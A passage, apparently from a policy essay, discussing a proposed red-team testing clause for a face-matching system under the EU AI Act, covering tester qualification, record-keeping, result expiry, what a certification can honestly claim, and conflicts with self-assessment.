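7. **Records:** the team keeps every successful photograph and a log of what it tried.
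8. **Expiry:** the result lapses after a year, or earlier if the provider retrains the matcher or a relevant new attack appears.

The practice test in the first item defines "skilled" in a way that another laboratory can check. A team that finds planted weaknesses 95% of the time has about a 91% chance of qualifying, compared with about 15% for a team that finds them 70% of the time. The test works only if the planted weaknesses resemble real ones and the organisers replace them before they become known.

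Suppose the testers hide 11 of the 500 faces. The laboratory can certify that three testers who met the entry requirement attacked this version for 15 days, with a full copy of it, and hid 11 faces. If somebody evaded the matcher the following month, that statement would still be true, but a claim that the matcher is robust against altered photographs would not. An authority could use the new attack to challenge the presumption of conformity without showing that the laboratory had made a mistake.

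The Commission would probably have some objections to the clause, because its checklist calls for reproducible tests and discourages requirements about the provider's competence. Having an independent laboratory do the work would be a good answer to the objection about competence, because the requirement would then concern the laboratory. As for reproducibility, the clause holds everything constant except the testers' ideas. Limits of this kind could go under the red-team heading in prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard.

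Attack testing is harder to combine with self-assessment. EN 17640 allows self-assessment only at the basic level, but under the AI Act it is the normal procedure for most uses in Annex III. A company that makes hiring software, for example, would have to supply its own attackers. They might know the product better than any outside team, but their employer would want the attacks to fail.
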